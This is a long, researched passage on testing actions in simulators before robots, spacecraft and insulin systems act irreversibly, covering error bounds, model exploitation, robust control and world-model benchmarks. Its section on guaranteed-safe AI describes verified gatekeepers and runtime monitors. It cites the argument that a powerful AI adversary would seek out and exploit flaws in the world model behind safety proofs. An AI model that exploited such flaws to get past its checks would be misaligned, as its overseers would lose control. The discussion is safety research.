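# Rehearsing decisions in simulation before irreversible actions by robots, spacecraft and medical systems

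## What rehearsing a decision in simulation means, and why it is thought safer

Rehearsing a decision in simulation means trying an action in a computer model before carrying it out in the world. Engineers do this for robots, spacecraft and medical devices, chiefly where a wrong action would cause irreparable damage. The model may run inside the machine at the moment of decision, or engineers may run it months earlier while training or testing the machine. Rehearsal is thought safer because a simulated crash hurts no one, but how far it prevents real crashes depends on whether the model predicts them.

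### A box on a crowded shelf

When a robot arm lifts a carton from a high warehouse shelf, it may bring down others that were leaning on it. *Collapse and Collision Aware Grasping for Cluttered Shelf Picking* (Pathak and Muthusamy, 2025) describes a planner for this problem. Software finds each box in a single colour image with depth readings, estimates its position and orientation, and places a copy in PyBullet, a physics simulator common in robotics research. The planner then pulls the target box out of the simulated stack. If other boxes move faster than a set threshold, it counts this as a collapse, resets the scene and tries removing the first box that fell. Once a box comes out without a collapse, the planner tries the target box again. The real arm moves only after the planner has a complete order of removals.

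A camera in front of a shelf cannot see how far back each box extends, so the planner repeats the simulation ten times with random depths. It also assumes that every box has the same friction coefficient, 0.75, and the same density, 1 kilogram per cubic metre, at which a 20-centimetre cube weighs 8 grams. The low density matters less than it seems to, because multiplying all the weights by the same factor would not change whether a stack balances. But a full carton resting on an empty one can behave quite differently from two equally heavy ones, and using a single density ignores that difference.

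Pathak and Muthusamy tested the planner against a fixed rule on a real robot arm. The rule removes boxes from the top down. Both methods extracted the target from an orderly stack, the planner in 43 seconds after removing two boxes and the rule in 88 seconds after removing four. On a disordered stack, only the planner succeeded. These results are encouraging, but they come from only eight experiments across two tasks. In a larger comparison using 2,500 photographs, the planner's success rates were 43 to 61 percent above the rule's. Those plans ran only in simulation, so the comparison could not expose errors in the simulation itself.

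### Why trial and error will not do

The arm could instead learn by pulling boxes and seeing what falls. Some of those pulls would be irreversible actions, meaning that nobody could undo the harm or try again. An empty carton that falls can go back on the shelf, but an injured worker may not recover, so whether a pull is reversible can depend on who is standing below. *When World Models Lie* (2026), a robotics paper on unreliable predictions, draws a related distinction between a robot arm's failures, which it treats as irreversible, and unfinished tasks, which leave the system intact. On that view, a machine should accept many needless stops to avoid one bad action.

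A planetary landing allows no practice attempts. According to NASA, friction with the Martian atmosphere slows a spacecraft for about four minutes, but it is still travelling at over 1,000 miles per hour with 100 seconds left. Mitcheltree, Steltzner and colleagues write that a meaningful end-to-end flight test on Earth was difficult for the Mars Science Laboratory mission. In *Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Verification and Validation*, Villar, Giovingo and colleagues (2018) also acknowledge that the team for the following rover mission could not fully test the system as it would fly.

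In drug dosing, the objection to learning on real patients is ethical as well as practical. Reinforcement learning, in which software improves its decisions by trial and error, would have to try bad doses to learn that they are bad. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* explains that a learner pursuing a short-term glucose target may prescribe too much insulin and cause dangerous hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar). *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* calls such risks unjustifiable outside a formal trial.

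### Simulators, world models and digital twins

A simulator is a program that predicts the result of taking an action in a given state. It can use physical equations, as PyBullet does, data, or both. A rollout is one simulated run of a sequence of actions.

A world model is a simulator learned from data. The term has become slippery: World Labs, in *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), notes that people apply it both to video generators that draw beautiful, physically impossible flames and to physics engines that simulate combustion faithfully. The AI company traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, give a narrower definition. A world model condenses what the machine has observed so far into an internal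 state, and then assigns probabilities to what an action would bring about:

$$P(\text{next state, next observation, task progress, safety cost, events} \mid \text{current state, action})$$

The vertical bar means "given", and the events include the end of a run. Task progress and safety cost are separate quantities, so an internal state can hold everything needed to predict success and still lack the detail that separates a safe action from a harmful one.

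A digital twin is a simulator of one particular machine, site or patient, kept up to date with data from it. In *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), the US National Academies make a two-way flow of information central to their definition. Measurements update the model, and the model's predictions inform decisions about the physical thing, either automatically or through a person. By that standard the simulated shelf is not quite a digital twin, because the planner builds it from one image and does not update it as boxes are removed.

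These differences affect what an engineer has to check. An engineer can read a physics simulator's assumptions, such as rigid boxes and constant friction, and question them one at a time. A world model's reliability depends on what its training data covered. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) identifies rare and safety-critical situations as a core difficulty because they are often out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data.

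Either kind of simulator leaves a sim-to-real gap, the difference between what happens in the simulator and what happens in the world under the same actions. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two quantities that people often run together. The reality gap concerns the environments themselves: how objects move and what sensors register. The performance gap concerns one controller $\pi$, and compares its expected total score $J$ in the simulator with its score in reality:

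$$G_{\text{perf}} = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$$

A controller that tolerates differences between simulation and reality can transfer well from an imperfect simulator, so Aljalbout and colleagues do not require the simulator to match the world exactly. But an average score is a poor guide to rare harm. A robot that drops one box in a thousand on somebody could score almost the same in simulation and in reality.

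### Three uses, and what each leaves in the machine

Wang and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a world model can affect decisions, and the distinction carries over to simulators in general.

The shelf planner compares actions at the moment of decision, so the simulator runs while the robot is working. This lets the planner rehearse the situation the robot is actually in, but a wrong prediction can immediately change the robot's next movement. The robot can also compare the prediction with what then happens, and a large mismatch can serve as a warning.

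Engineers can also use a simulator beforehand to train a controller over many simulated runs. The finished controller may run without the simulator, but it can retain the simulator's biases, with no recorded predictions to reveal them. *Bimanual Shelf Picking Planner Based on Collapse Prediction* (2021) uses an intermediate approach to the same shelf problem. The physics simulator generates training data in advance, and the two-armed robot relies on a collapse predictor learned from those data. For medicines, *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing* says that trust in a dosing rule trained in simulation depends on how closely the simulated patients resemble real ones.

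The remaining use of simulation is to test a finished system before release. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks in robots and other physical AI systems, stresses that simulation lets engineers stage rare hazards that would be too dangerous to reproduce in reality. For the Mars 2020 landing, Giovingo, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Flight Systems Verification & Validation*, describe an end-to-end simulation that draws on validated models of the atmosphere, the terrain and the spacecraft. Such testing does not change the system, but people use the results to decide whether to launch or sell it. According to Wang and colleagues, the value of those results depends on how independent the simulator is of the system under test and how well it covers real operating conditions. If engineers train and test a controller in the same simulator, the test will tend to miss errors introduced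 in training.

### The safety argument in five claims

Wang and colleagues follow a decision through six stages: observation, internal state, prediction, choice of plan, physical action and feedback. An error at any stage can affect the later ones. The argument that rehearsal makes a single irreversible action safe depends on five claims.

1. The rehearsed situation matches the real one. Pathak and Muthusamy name this as their planner's key limitation, because a single depth image can put boxes in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues offer the hypothetical case of a robot whose internal state loses an obstacle that has passed out of view. The robot may then predict a clear path and choose it, even though its planner works as designed.

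2. The simulator predicts the outcomes that matter for harm. A small average error can hide a disastrous one at the moment of contact. Engineers examine this claim by validation, which compares predictions with real measurements for a stated use. The shelf simulator watches for sudden movements of boxes, so success at predicting those would not validate it for injuries to people. *Physical AI* (2026) gives an example from assembly work: a simulator credits an insertion because the part reached the right depth, although it would not hold in a real fixture.

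3. The planner has not exploited the simulator's errors. A planner looks for the action with the best predicted outcome, and some actions look best only because the simulator is wrong about them. This tendency, model exploitation, means that the chosen action can be riskier than the simulator's average error suggests.

4. The action executed is the one rehearsed. The shelf simulator draws each box forward from its centre, with random vibration, to imitate a suction gripper. A real gripper may take hold off-centre or lose suction halfway. Delay matters too, because the world moves on while the machine computes. Aljalbout and colleagues add a humbler cause, the battery: a drop in voltage reduces the force a motor can deliver, and simulators rarely model it.

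5. A fallback exists if the prediction fails. A fallback is a simpler action or controller that takes over when the main one looks unsafe, and it has to be both feasible and in time. *WAtcher* (2026) describes a robot arm that predicts the outcome of each short sequence of movements and substitutes a limited retreat for those it judges hazardous. Hazardous trials fell from 27.0 to 10.8 percent. The retreat itself relies on the prediction, though, so a hazardous movement that the model passes as safe still goes ahead.

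The fallback has to keep the system safe when any of the other four claims fails. Suppose, for illustration, that each of those claims held in 95 percent of decisions and that they failed independently. All four would hold together in about 81 percent of decisions, and in the rest, nearly one in five, safety would depend on the fallback or on luck. Independence is a generous assumption, because one bad camera image could spoil both the rehearsal and the check meant to catch its errors. Wang and colleagues therefore want safeguards that rely on partly separate sensors and models.

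### Alternatives to rehearsal

Aljalbout and colleagues note that cautious real-world trials have no sim-to-real gap, but hardware costs money, the trials take human labour, and they are difficult to repeat exactly. Such trials suit actions that can be tried on a small scale first. A robot arm can move slowly among empty boxes, and a clinical trial can start with a low dose under close watch. A spacecraft landing can't be tried this way, although engineers can test its hardware piece by piece. Medicine treats clinical trials as the proper test, yet few learned treatment rules have reached one. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 and found that three had evaluated their models in a prospective human trial, two had used a simulated environment, and the other 45 had relied on past records alone.

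Fixed rules need no simulator, and anyone can inspect them. The top-down rule cleared an orderly shelf in 98 seconds, faster than the shelf planner's 116, but failed to clear a disordered one. Fixed dosing protocols have a similar weakness when patients respond differently, but the case for replacing them is still partly theoretical. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* says learned dosing could adapt to each patient, but calls for prospective validation before anyone deploys it.

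Physical barriers protect people without any need for prediction as long as people stay outside them, but inspection and repair bring workers within the machine's reach. In November 2023, a robot at a South Korean vegetable plant killed a man whose employer had sent him to check whether it was working properly, as CBS News reported in *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023). Police described the robot as a simple machine that moved boxes onto pallets. The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death* cites a count of at least 41 deaths from industrial robots in the United States between 1992 and 2017. A barrier also offers little protection to a patient or a spacecraft, because the machine acts directly on the thing at risk.

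A person can make the decision instead, with or without a simulator's advice. *A Multi-Modal Interaction Framework for Efficient Human-Robot Collaborative Shelf Picking* (2025) uses simulation to map which boxes support which others, so that a robot and a human can work on a stack together. A person can notice things that the simulator omits, such as a colleague walking past, but needs time to decide. A radio signal takes about three minutes to reach Mars even at its closest, so nobody on Earth can step in during the last 100 seconds of a landing.

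## What theory guarantees when the simulator is wrong

Theorems can bound how much a simulator's errors distort its estimate of failure, if the size of those errors is known. They apply mainly to two of the five claims behind rehearsal: that the simulator predicts harm, and that the planner has not exploited the simulator's mistakes.

### How small errors accumulate

Consider a robot arm that clears a shelf in 200 short movements. For each movement, the simulator assigns probabilities to the possible next states, and these differ somewhat from the real probabilities. A common measure of the difference is total variation, which *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) defines for two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ as

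$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\nu)=\sup_A|\mu(A)-\nu(A)|$$

Total variation is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one event $A$. If a box has a 1 percent chance of falling in the simulator and a 3 percent chance in reality, the total variation is at least 0.02. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcomes in common.

Let $\varepsilon$ be an upper limit on this distance that holds in every state and for every action. Now imagine a simulated run and a real run that start in the same state under the same controller. By a standard result in probability, one can pair the two runs so that, while they still agree, they part at the next step with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. They therefore agree through all $H$ steps with a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$. One run can fail without the other only if they have parted,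 so

$$|P_{\text{real}}(\text{failure})-P_{\text{sim}}(\text{failure})|\le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$$

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) reaches the same rate by tracking how much the two distributions overlap after each step. Its two-state example shows why nobody can improve on that rate without knowing more about the errors. One system always stays in its good state, while the other leaves it with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and never returns. If the first is the simulator and the second is reality, the simulated probability of failure over $H$ steps is zero and the real probability is exactly $1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$.

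The original simulation lemma, from Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), concerns a controller's expected score rather than its chance of failure. If every transition probability and payoff in the model is close enough to the truth, the controller's score in the model is close to its real score. Each time the number of steps doubles, the proof requires the probabilities to be at least four times as accurate. Lobel and Parr point out that the usual proofs of later versions overstate the effect of model error because they count the same misplaced probability more than once. For example, adding up an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 over 2,000 steps gives a meaningless 200 percent, whereas the formula above gives 86 percent.

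### What 3,000 clean runs are worth

Suppose engineers simulate the shelf-clearing arm 3,000 times without a failure. If the simulated failure rate were $p$, the chance of 3,000 clean runs would be $(1-p)^{3000}$, which falls below 5 percent once $p$ exceeds about 0.1 percent. The engineers can be 95 percent confident that the simulated failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. But with $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $H=200$, the real failure rate could exceed the simulated one by up to $1-0.999^{200}$, or about 18 percentage points, because of errors in the simulator.

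Three million clean runs would push the simulated failure rate below 0.0001 percent and leave the 18 percent where it was. Only a smaller $\varepsilon$ or a shorter run reduces it:

| Error per step, $\varepsilon$ | 10 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 86.6% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 18.1% | 63.2% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

Justifying a smaller $\varepsilon$ requires knowledge of the real machine. To reduce the gap to 0.1 percent over 200 steps, $\varepsilon$ must be about 0.000005. To rule out an unmodelled failure of that probability by observation alone, again with 95 percent confidence, engineers would need about 600,000 real movements without one. That is 3,000 runs of 200 movements each, so the simulator would have saved no real trials. It saves trials only when engineers have other grounds for trusting it, such as well-established physical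 laws, tests of separate parts or experience with similar machines.

The calculation also depends on the simulation starting in the correct state. If a bad camera image puts the simulated boxes in the wrong place 5 percent of the time, the possible gap rises from 18 to 22 percent. Kearns and Singh likewise assume that the learner can observe the state of its environment, but acknowledge that this may be impractical.

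### Why the worst case is often loose

The real probability of failure reaches the limit only if every error pushes towards failure and the machine never recovers. Many errors don't push towards failure. For example, a simulator may be wrong about whether a loose box slides left or right when both directions are harmless, but total variation still counts that error in full. The limit $\varepsilon$ also has to cover the worst state and action, which a typical run may never visit. A controller that measures its position after each movement can also correct some deviations before they matter.

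An exact form of the simulation lemma, which Jamieson presents in lecture notes on reinforcement learning, shows which errors count:

$$Q^{\pi}-\hat Q^{\pi}=\gamma\,(I-\gamma \hat P^{\pi})^{-1}(P-\hat P)\,V^{\pi}$$

The left side is the error in the predicted score of controller $\pi$. On the right, $P-\hat P$ is the difference between the real and simulated transition probabilities, and $V^{\pi}$ is the real expected score from each state onward. The remaining factors add up the effects over time, with $\gamma$ giving later steps less weight. Because the equation multiplies the model's error by $V^{\pi}$, confusing two states adds no error to the predicted score if they have the same $V^{\pi}$. The error may be large if the simulator confuses a firm grip with a slipping one, even if the two look almost the same to a camera.

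The bound is useless for many physics simulators. PyBullet, the simulator in the shelf example, normally predicts a single next state rather than a range of possibilities. Unless the real box stops at exactly that point, the total variation is 1, and the formula allows any failure rate from 0 to 100 percent. Lobel and Parr mention related work that bounds errors over several steps differently, for systems where nearby states lead to nearby outcomes, but a box on the verge of toppling fits that assumption poorly.

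A large worst-case figure is therefore not evidence that a machine is dangerous. The bound can be loose, but that doesn't make the machine safe, because in the two-state example an ordinary fault missing from the simulator is enough to reach the limit. Judging whether a particular machine is safe requires measuring its simulator's errors.

### How a planner finds the simulator's mistakes

Those measurements usually cover a sample of actions, but a planner searches well beyond that sample. Lobel and Parr show that the plan that scores best in an imperfect model can do worse than the truly best plan by up to twice the model's error in scoring a single plan. The model's score may be too low for the truly best plan and too high for the chosen one, and the second error causes the harm when actions are irreversible.

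Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that each carry a true risk of 5 percent. The simulator's estimate for each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. An engineer who checked a few plans at random would find no bias. But the planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate, and the lowest of 100 such errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below zero. The chosen plan therefore appears to carry a risk of about 2.5 percent, when its true risk is still 5 percent.

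Searching more plans widens the gap between the chosen plan's simulated risk and its true risk. With 10,000 such plans, the simulated risk would be closer to 1.2 percent, while the true risk would still be 5 percent. Simulating the chosen plan again does not help, because the error comes from the simulator rather than from chance in a single rollout. A second simulator with independent errors would, on average, estimate the plan's risk correctly.

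The example is deliberately extreme. Real plans differ in risk, and finding a safer one is useful. If the true risks varied as widely as the simulator's errors, about half of the chosen plan's apparent advantage would be real. An error can also affect all the plans, for instance when the simulator uses the wrong friction for every box. If such an error shifted every estimate equally, it would not change which plan was chosen, but every estimate would still be wrong.

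### Penalizing uncertain predictions

One remedy is to make the simulator pessimistic wherever it has little data. In an early version of this, Kearns and Singh replace every state that the learner has not tried often enough with a single dead end that gives no reward. Real rewards in their setting are never negative, so a controller cannot score higher in this reduced model than in the real world. Their learner also uses the dead end to find places worth exploring, which is sensible only where exploring is harmless.

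*MOPO* (2020) adapts the idea to world models that learn from a fixed set of past records, with no chance to try anything new. Instead of blocking unfamiliar actions, it lowers their predicted reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general formula:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $r$ is the predicted reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $u$ measures the model's uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A related method, MOReL, builds a pessimistic model that discourages the controller from leaving known regions.

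*MOPO* proves that the resulting controller can do about as well as any controller that keeps to states where $u$ is small. The theorem requires $u$ to be an "admissible error estimator", meaning that it is at least as large as the model's true error. Nobody knows the true error for a real machine, so researchers train several models on the same records and use the spread of their predictions as $u$. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) calls such measures heuristics. The theorem's guarantee does not necessarily hold when they are used.

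The penalty can also reduce performance. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) explains that, in theory, MOPO should only improve on the decisions in its records, provided that its uncertainty estimates are well calibrated and $\lambda$ is well chosen. In practice, it often falls short of expert performance even when the records contain expert decisions. Choosing $\lambda$ by trial and error on patients would reintroduce the danger the method is meant to avoid. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines the same penalty with a different training algorithm, for use on real robots.

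Pessimism fails when the models share a mistake. If every model learned from records of dry cartons, they may all predict the same firm grip on a damp one. Their disagreement and the penalty are then both close to zero, and no choice of $\lambda$ can correct the error. Disagreement can reveal only those gaps in the data that lead the models to different predictions.

A penalty for uncertainty may not prevent an irreversible action, because the planner will still choose the action if its predicted reward is high enough. Where the harm is a crushed hand, engineers may prefer a hard limit.

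### Guarantees for every disturbance within a bound

Control engineers have long worked with such limits. Instead of asking how likely an error is, they assume a largest possible one and look for a controller that stays safe whatever happens within it. In symbols,

$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t,a_t)+w_t,\qquad |w_t|\le W$$

where $f$ is the simulator's prediction from state $x_t$ and action $a_t$, and $w_t$ is a disturbance that stands for everything the simulator gets wrong.

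For example, slack in the joints and other unmodelled effects might shift a gripper by up to 2 millimetres at each step as it passes close to a stack of boxes. Without correction, the shifts could add up to 20 millimetres in ten steps. If the arm measures its position and removes half of the deviation at each step, the deviation can never exceed 4 millimetres, because half of 4 plus another 2 is 4 again. A path with more than 4 millimetres of clearance is then safe however long the run, as long as no single shift exceeds 2 millimetres. The probability bound, by contrast, grows with every step.

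Robust predictive control builds this reasoning into a planner. At each step, the controller plans several moves ahead and accepts only a plan that stays safe under every disturbance within the assumed limits. It carries out the first move, measures the new state and plans again. Designers usually require each plan to end in a state from which a simple backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If the planner finds no new plan, the controller can follow the rest of the old one. A robot arm can often meet the end-state requirement by stopping, but a spacecraft in the last seconds of a descent cannot stop, so its plan has to remain safe all the way to the ground.

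Reachability analysis starts with the set of failure states and adds every state from which some permitted disturbance can force the system into that set, whatever the controller does. It repeats this until the set stops growing. From any state outside the final set, the controller always has a safe action. The calculation quickly becomes enormous. An arm with six joints has six positions and six speeds, and dividing each into 100 values gives $10^{24}$ combinations. This is one reason researchers train safety filters to approximate the answer.

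The guarantee holds only if disturbances stay within the assumed bound. If the gripper's disturbances reach 3 millimetres rather than 2, two in the same direction produce a deviation of 4.5 millimetres, which exceeds the margin. The gripper might still miss the boxes, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will. A wider bound would cover larger disturbances, but if it is too wide, no path between the boxes has enough clearance and the robot cannot work at all.

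Designers must choose $W$ using either engineering judgement or past errors. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting it from past errors, but a bound set this way will sometimes be exceeded. If the chance of a disturbance exceeding it is up to 0.1 percent at each step, the chance of this happening at least once in 200 steps can again reach 18 percent. Robust control improves on the simulation lemma by making all errors inside the bound harmless, but the risk from errors outside it still accumulates in the same way.

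### Proofs of safety relative to a world model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending such guarantees to AI systems in general. Under their proposal, a safety-critical system should have a world model that describes how its actions affect its surroundings, a specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of harm, that anybody can check. They argue that testing alone cannot provide this guarantee, because testers may miss a serious fault and conditions change after release. A self-driving car's million safe miles, for example, might no longer be informative if human drivers became more aggressive around such cars.

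In this proposal, "world model" covers more than a simulator learned from data. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, just above having no explicit model. Level 3 requires models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 requires models that are provably faithful simplifications of physical law. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. One system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. The model of people can include a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must then check every one, much as a robust controller allows for every disturbance within its bound.

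A proof about a model applies to the real world only to the extent that the model is accurate. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library says of this approach that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world, and the speaker would rather spend that effort examining specific threats directly. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues formally that if none of the models a system can consider is right, a policy may pass the verifier and still be catastrophic.

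A proof can leave out much of what could go wrong. According to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck on the onboard software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The guarantee covered bugs in the software, but not the physical landing or even a defective transistor in the computer. The essay cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so removing every bug would leave the other 80 percent. Some of the essay criticizes promises of zero risk, which is unfair to a proposal that also accepts probabilistic limits on risk. But its point about Perseverance applies to those limits too, because they also depend on what the model includes.

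Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection and give three replies.

- A world model should include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model yields a weaker guarantee. Their illustration is the accumulation formula again: if a policy is provably safe in the model, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, the policy is safe in reality with a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$.
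- An AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would itself show that sufficiently accurate models are possible.
- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The first reply is sound, but it needs a trustworthy $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 per step, even a flawless proof supports only 82 percent confidence over 200 steps. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that many machine-learning methods are prone to being "confidently incorrect" in novel situations, which is where an estimate of $\varepsilon$ is most likely to be too low. The second reply concerns very capable AI and does not apply to a warehouse arm or an insulin pump, which can do serious harm without being able to predict much. The third seems right to me but incomplete. Explicit assumptions are easier to criticize, but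 that alone does not show that a proof is worth the effort.

The accuracy a model needs also depends on what is searching for its flaws. Omohundro, one of the proposal's co-authors, argues that weak models often suffice against a typical human adversary, but that a powerful AI adversary will look for flaws in the model and try to exploit them. A planner can have a similar effect without hostile intent, because searching 10,000 plans for the lowest predicted risk favours those whose risk the model most underestimates.

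As of 2026, nobody has a general method for building world models good enough for such proofs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists such models as a research goal and describes faithful simplifications of physical law as challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more hopeful, and cites early work on learned models whose error can be measured. Its central proposal, an agent that refines its model and verifies its behaviour as it learns, is still a research programme.

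The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding an attempt to make the idea practical, with a budget of £59 million according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The original plan was to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees in critical industries, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved so quickly that there was less reason to develop specialized ones for the job. The programme's revised thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves £18 million from that work to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

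The current programme's first applications will be in cybersecurity, where verified software has a track record. Ammann cites an earlier US programme whose verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Medical devices are among the hoped-for applications as the current programme's tools mature. Spacecraft flight dynamics and robots that work among people appear only in a longer list of possible applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

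Faster proving does not by itself make a world model more accurate. Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The programme also calls for monitors that check, while a system is running, whether new observations fit its mathematical model. During a landing burn, a warning from such a monitor is useful only if it arrives while the spacecraft can still take a different action.

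## Measurements of how far simulators differ from reality

The theoretical guarantees require an estimate of the simulator's error. The most direct way to measure this error is to run the same actions in the simulator and in the world and compare the results. Robotics researchers have begun to do this for learned world models, which can generate convincing videos that show the wrong outcome. Some have used a physics simulator as the reference when a real robot was impractical, but this is a less demanding test of a learned model.

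### Seven world models and the same recorded movements

Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven video-generating world models in *WorldOracle*. They recorded robots and human hands picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Each model received the opening camera view and the full sequence of recorded movements, then generated a video of the result. Because the real and generated videos had the same start and movements, most differences between them were model errors, although a real attempt can also turn out differently when repeated.

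The test set contains 335 recordings. People controlled the movements in 275 of them, which last about two minutes each and include several attempts at a task. About 40 percent of those attempts fail. Including failures matters for safety because a model that always showed a successful ending would do well on a test containing only successes.

The models reproduced the arm's position much more accurately than the object's. In the first 30 seconds of the human-operated recordings on one robot, Nvidia's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 out of 100 for the position of the arm and 45.4 for the position of the object. Another model, IRASim, scored 78.8 and 29.1. Duan and colleagues found the same gap in every model they tested, with both robots and with human hands, probably because the recorded movements largely determine where the arm goes, whereas the object's path depends on contact.

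In one generated video, the gripper picks up a piece of fruit that the real gripper missed. In another, the arm follows roughly the right path but leaves open a drawer that the real robot closed. A planner that checked only the arm's path would miss both errors.

A separate score measures whether each attempt ended in the right physical state, such as the fruit being in the gripper. Over the first 30 seconds, GE-Sim 2.0 scored 73, the best of five models on the same robot, and the others scored 51 to 56. Over whole recordings, as errors accumulated, the best score fell to 60 and the others to between 33 and 42. For a rough comparison, a model that showed every attempt succeeding would score about 60 if each attempt had a single pass-or-fail criterion. Over two minutes, even the best model may therefore have been no more informative about outcomes than assuming that every attempt succeeds.

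The physical score treats wrongly predicted successes and wrongly predicted failures as equally bad. A safety engineer would want separate rates for the two errors, because only a wrongly predicted success would lead a robot to go ahead with a bad action.

There is also some doubt about the scores because a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, judged the outcomes. Khose, Zhang and colleagues report that no single such model reliably predicts whether a robot has completed a task, and that combining several does not cancel their biases. Duan and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing outcomes that are easy to see, and people agreed with the physical score and the other measures in 88 to 93 percent of comparisons. They also replaced the final image in each of 40 attempts with one from before the outcome changed, and the physical score fell by 68 percent on average.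 If every older image contradicted the criterion, the score should have fallen by nearly 100 percent, so the judge may have accepted some wrong outcomes.

### Why imagined success is the dangerous error

In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) tested whether a world model overestimates or underestimates how often OpenVLA, a program that controls robot arms, completes a set of tasks. OpenVLA chose each action from images generated by the world model, which then generated the images that followed, and the AI model GPT-4o judged whether the task was complete. For the true success rate, they ran OpenVLA in LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator. The results therefore show how far a learned simulator departed from a conventional one, and the difference from a real robot could be larger.

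The world model's training data included runs by OpenVLA, so OpenVLA's normal actions were similar to ones in that data. Quevedo and colleagues added random noise to these actions to produce ones unlike the training data.

| Actions | Tasks | True success rate | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | LIBERO-Spatial | 91% | 69% |
| Familiar | LIBERO-Object | 72% | 56% |
| Familiar | LIBERO-Goal | 56% | 28% |
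| Familiar | LIBERO-Long | 47% | 16% |
| Slightly noisy | All | 9% | 50% |
| Noisier | All | 6% | 28% |
| Noisiest | All | 0% | 12% |

The world model underrated familiar actions by 16 to 31 percentage points and overrated unfamiliar ones by 12 to 41. GPT-4o, which judged the runs, is probably not the main cause of the overrating. In tests by Quevedo and colleagues, it labeled none of the failed runs from LIBERO as successes, and only 3 percent of the failures in a set of real-robot videos.

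Underestimating an action's chance of success wastes time, because the robot stops unnecessarily or engineers run more tests. An overestimate lets a bad action go ahead, and if the action is irreversible, people discover the error only after the harm. If engineers approved any controller with a predicted success rate of at least 45 percent, they would approve the slightly noisy version of OpenVLA, which actually succeeds 9 percent of the time, and reject the normal version on two sets of tasks where it succeeds about half the time. Model exploitation adds to the danger by steering a planner towards actions that the simulator overrates.

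Quevedo and colleagues emphasize that the world model preserved rankings. It correctly ordered the four sets of tasks by difficulty for OpenVLA, and the three noisy versions by performance. But the ranking may not hold between familiar and unfamiliar actions. The predicted success rate is 42 percent for the four familiar rows, averaged equally, and 50 percent for the slightly noisy version, while the true rates are about 67 and 9 percent. The 50 percent estimate has a standard error of 15 points, so this reversal could be due to chance. Even so, I would use such rankings to decide which controller to test next, not to decide that one is safe to run.

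One plausible reason models imagine success is that most attempts in their training data succeed. Duan and colleagues made sure that about 20 percent of the attempts in their own training recordings were failed or clumsy, so that models would not learn to associate every movement with success. The low outcome scores suggest that this was not enough.

### Models that ignore the action

A world model is useless for comparing actions if its predictions hardly depend on them. In *Imagining Before Acting*, a thesis on robot planning, Pan (2026) warns that world models can "silently ignore actions while producing excellent predictions".

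In *Nano World Models*, Huang, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a model on a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The versions differed in how they compressed images into internal states. For each version, the researchers compared how far the predicted final state was from the goal under the correct actions, no movement and random actions.

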